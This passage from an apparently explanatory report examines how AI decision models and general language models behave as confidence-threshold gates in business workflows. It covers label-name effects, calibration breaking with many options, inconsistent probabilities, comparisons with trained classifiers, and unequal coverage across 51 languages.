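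On the question about Wikipedia discussions, 97% of the answers flipped. Four of the larger open decision models flipped at most 10% of their answers on any set of questions. The general language models flipped between 17% and 49% of their answers to the workflow questions.

Developers can accidentally give the name "yes" to an option that means no. For example, an expense program might have a field called "flag", where "yes" means that a claim breaks the rules, and later reuse it for a question about whether the claim is valid. Neutral names such as "o1" and "o2", with all the meaning in the descriptions, nearly eliminated the effect for Jev.

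The wording of the question also affects a decision model's accuracy. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, models had to prioritize a support ticket using a written three-part rule. Jev was the most accurate of the decision models, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points when the researchers reworded the rule. A company should therefore finalize the wording of the question before choosing a threshold, as it should with the prompt for a general language model.

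Most decision models keep the same answer when the options are reordered, but OpenAI's service was one of the exceptions in the SO-Arena tests. Li and colleagues measured its consistency at about 0.7, on a scale where 0 means random choices and 1 means the same choice every time. Most models scored above 0.8.

#### Why 150 options broke a correction

Adding options usually makes a question harder. When Rafe and Das increased the number of categories for the same assistant requests from 5 to 150, Jev's accuracy fell from 99% to 91% and Kev-9B's from 98% to 85%. Accuracy fell much further for Laya, the open model that accepted almost no SQuAD answers at 95% accuracy in the earlier comparison. Its English version dropped from 85% with 20 options to 2% with 50, because the option descriptions exceeded its input limit and the software cut them off.

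On questions with 150 options, Kev-9B remained fairly accurate, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Its developer had fitted a temperature of 2.30 on questions with few options, and the model applies this correction to every question. On the 150-option questions, the correction raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.377.

The formula for temperature scaling shows how this can happen. Applying a temperature T to probabilities is equivalent to raising each one to the power 1/T and then dividing by their sum. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.90 before the correction, and the others share the remaining 0.10 equally. With T at 2.30, the top probability becomes:

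| Number of options | Top probability after the correction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 150 | 0.13 |

Raising a very small probability to the power 1/2.30 makes it many times larger, and with 149 small probabilities the increases add up. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would send this case to a person in all three rows, but with 150 options even a threshold of 0.2 would do so. Refitting the temperature on labelled cases with the same number of options as the gate will use corrects this.

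### Probabilities that don't add up

If the chance that a claim is within policy is 0.7, the chance that it isn't must be 0.3. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether Jev's answers follow such rules. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Some items were about whether one sentence follows from another, and others were about what a medical study had found. For each label, they asked Jev whether the label applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not.

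The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Variation between identical requests would account for a gap of only about 0.013, so most of the inconsistency came from the way Jev answers the two questions. Jev was still more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, which was off by 0.122 when it stated probabilities in its reply and by 0.293 when the researchers read its token probabilities.

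Jev did worse when the researchers asked about each of the three labels separately. The probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, because Jev's probabilities for "yes" tended to be slightly too high. When Jev had to choose among the labels in a single question, the format guaranteed that the probabilities added up to 1. But the probability of a given label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

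Suppose the expense company asks Jev whether a claim is within policy and sets a threshold of 0.90. It then adds a third option, "not enough information", which turns the question into a choice. A claim that scored 0.93 before might now score 0.84, although the claim has not changed. Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe itself advises developers not to carry a threshold from one question format to another.

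The inconsistencies were smaller when Jev was confident. When it gave a label a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, its answers to the opposite questions were inconsistent by only 0.018 on average. A high threshold would therefore avoid the largest inconsistencies.

Very high thresholds would be a different problem for Jev, because it returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, and all 4,320 of its yes-or-no answers in this study were between 0.01 and 0.99. The expense company's threshold of 0.975 would therefore have the same effect as one of 0.98, and the threshold of 0.9975 for a $2,000 flight would send every such flight to a person.

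### Trained classifiers and general language models

A company that already has labelled cases may not need a decision model. Rafe and Das trained a conventional classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, on examples from each task. It has less than half a billion parameters, but it was right on 79% of the workflow decisions and 95% of the assistant requests, while Jev was right on 73% and 91%. On banking questions with 77 categories, the classifier was right on 95% and Jev on 82%. The classifier was also better at separating out-of-scope requests from in-scope ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989.

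The advantage depends on having labelled examples and a stable list of options. A similar classifier without task-specific training was right on only 41% of the workflow decisions. If the finance department adds a new expense category every month, writing a description of it for Jev may be easier than collecting examples and retraining a classifier. The department would still need some labelled cases to choose a threshold.

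The next table compares models that Rafe and Das did not train on the tasks. Coverage is the largest share of a model's decisions that could be accepted with at most 5% errors. The threshold was chosen on the same answers, so these figures are not held-out results like those above. Gemma's probabilities come from the text it generated, and Qwen's from the token probability of each option's name.

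| Model | Accuracy: workflows | Accuracy: requests | Coverage: workflows | Coverage: requests | Cost per 1,000 workflow decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2% | 91.3% | 13% | 93% | $0.008 |
| Kev-9B | 71.2% | 85.0% | 12% | 61% | $0.015 |
| Nimble-9B | 68.5% | 86.0% | 20% | 66% | $0.053 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.1% | 94.2% | 12% | 97% | $0.062 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 73.3% | 91.2% | 42% | 86% | $0.058 |

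General language models can also serve as gates. Qwen was about as accurate as Jev on the workflows but could accept three times as many decisions. Jev is cheaper and faster, but for the expense gate, Qwen's higher coverage would be worth far more to a company that pays $5 for each review than Jev's saving of five cents per thousand decisions.

However, how a program reads a general model's probabilities can make them useless. When the researchers read Gemma's token probabilities instead of its stated ones, the top option had a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of the assistant requests. Because almost all the scores were the same, no threshold had a guarantee. Stated probabilities are usable only if the program can parse them, and it couldn't parse 77% of the replies that another model, Mistral Small, gave to a question about emotions.

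A cheap decision model can also handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a more expensive one. Rafe and Das combined Jev with a small open model adapted from one trained on the assistant requests. The small model passed 25% of the requests to Jev, and together they were right 92.7% of the time, at 43% of the cost of using Jev alone. Jev alone was right 91.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

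Decision models fall further behind on problems that require several steps. Li and colleagues gave 21 models 2,919 tasks in 11 fields, using a score that puts most weight on the hardest tasks. Jev scored 60.4 and OpenAI's Decisions API scored 53.6. GPT-6 Luna, which shares its name with the model behind that API, scored 79.7 when it could reason before answering. The gaps were largest in maths, science and code. On questions about sentiment and general knowledge, the best decision models did about as well as GPT-6 Luna. Checking a dinner against a price limit is probably closer to those questions, but working out a travel allowance over several days and currencies may be closer to the maths, science and code tasks.

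#### A developer's claim to beat Jev

In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) introduces a family of open decision models and reports that the smaller one can automate 76% of decisions at 95% accuracy, compared with 59% for Jev and zero for five general language models. These are the developer's own results, and more than half of the 10,238 answers came from a benchmark that Jothi created. Jothi also measured the share of decisions that could be automated on the same answers used to set the confidence cut-off.

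The small model has a feature that would suit expense claims. Ordinary software finds the dates and amounts in a document and calculates facts such as whether a total exceeds a limit. The model then learns when to rely on those facts. The small model was right on all 300 questions about whether an invoice exceeded a limit, while the larger Beveridge model, which lacks this feature, was right on 85%. When Jothi switched off the calculated facts, accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 93.0% to 75.6%. The software doesn't compare due dates with today's date, and the model was right only 27% of the time about how late an invoice was, below the 35% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

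The model's calibration also varied, with an ECE of 0.029 on Jothi's benchmark but 0.170 on a public set of workflow decisions. On the workflow set, it gave only 14% of its answers a score of at least 0.8, and 97% of those were right, so a threshold of 0.8 would have sent many correct answers to review.

The zero for general models reflects how they report confidence more than how much they know. Each model gave its maximum score to between 23% and 67% of its answers, and fewer than 95% of those answers were right, so no threshold could reach the 95% target. At a target of 90%, two of the five could automate more than 70% of decisions, close to Jev's 77%. Rafe and Das's results show that other models, or other ways of reading the probabilities, can meet a 95% target on some tasks.

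### One threshold in 51 languages

A company with employees in several countries might use the same threshold for everyone. Yao and colleagues tested a single threshold on 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant, each in 51 languages. They sent the requests to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with the question and options in English. They accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9.

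One request asked for the time. OpenAI's model chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave it probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. The gate would have handled the English version automatically and sent the other two to a person.

Across the whole test, all three services accepted a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. A good gate should produce some of this gap, because the models were usually less accurate in other languages. To isolate the rest, the researchers looked only at requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language. For these requests, the fourth row of the table shows how much more often the gate accepted the English version, averaged over the other 50 languages.

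| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| English advantage on answers correct in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| The same, after translation into English | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| English lead in coverage at a 5% error target | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
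| The same, after translation into English | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

Expected calibration error would not have revealed that OpenAI's service had lower coverage in some languages than in English. Coverage was up to 32 points lower, but the calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure. A model can be well calibrated in two languages and still give lower confidence scores in one of them.

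The test requests were originally in English, which might have given that language an advantage. Yao and colleagues therefore tried 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations of them into English. The gates still favoured the English versions, by 25 to 33 points on requests answered correctly in both languages.

Translating each request into English before it reached the gate almost eliminated the advantage at a threshold of 0.9. In Swahili, coverage on OpenAI's service rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English, but the error rate among accepted requests also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. Khmer still trailed English by 14 to 17 points on all three services. Translation also adds a model call to every request.

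Giving each language its own threshold does not produce equal coverage. When the researchers set each threshold to allow 5% errors, mean coverage in the other languages was still 17 to 19 points below English. Translation clearly narrowed this gap for Microsoft and Perplexity, but the change for OpenAI could have been due to chance. The gap remains because the scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages, or because there are more wrong answers to remove, and a different threshold can't fix either problem.

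Separate thresholds also require a lot of labelled data. With 300 labelled requests per language, or 15,300 in total, the researchers could certify a 5% error rate in 63% of trials for Microsoft and 55% for Perplexity. For OpenAI, they succeeded in 18% of trials even with 500 requests per language.

A gate can also treat groups unequally if the answers it accepts are wrong more often for one group than for another, much as police software returned false matches more often for some ethnic groups. Yao and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues, which showed that accepting only confident answers can widen the differences between groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of claims in English and 80% in Swahili. If its mistakes get low confidence scores in English but high ones in Swahili, a threshold might raise accuracy on accepted English claims to 98% and leave it at 80% on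 accepted Swahili claims. Average accuracy would improve, but the gap between the languages would grow from 10 points to 18.

In the assistant test, at most 8.2% of accepted requests were wrong in any language, so the main harm was a longer wait for a person. At the same threshold of 0.9, the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu when OpenAI's model judged whether one sentence followed from another.
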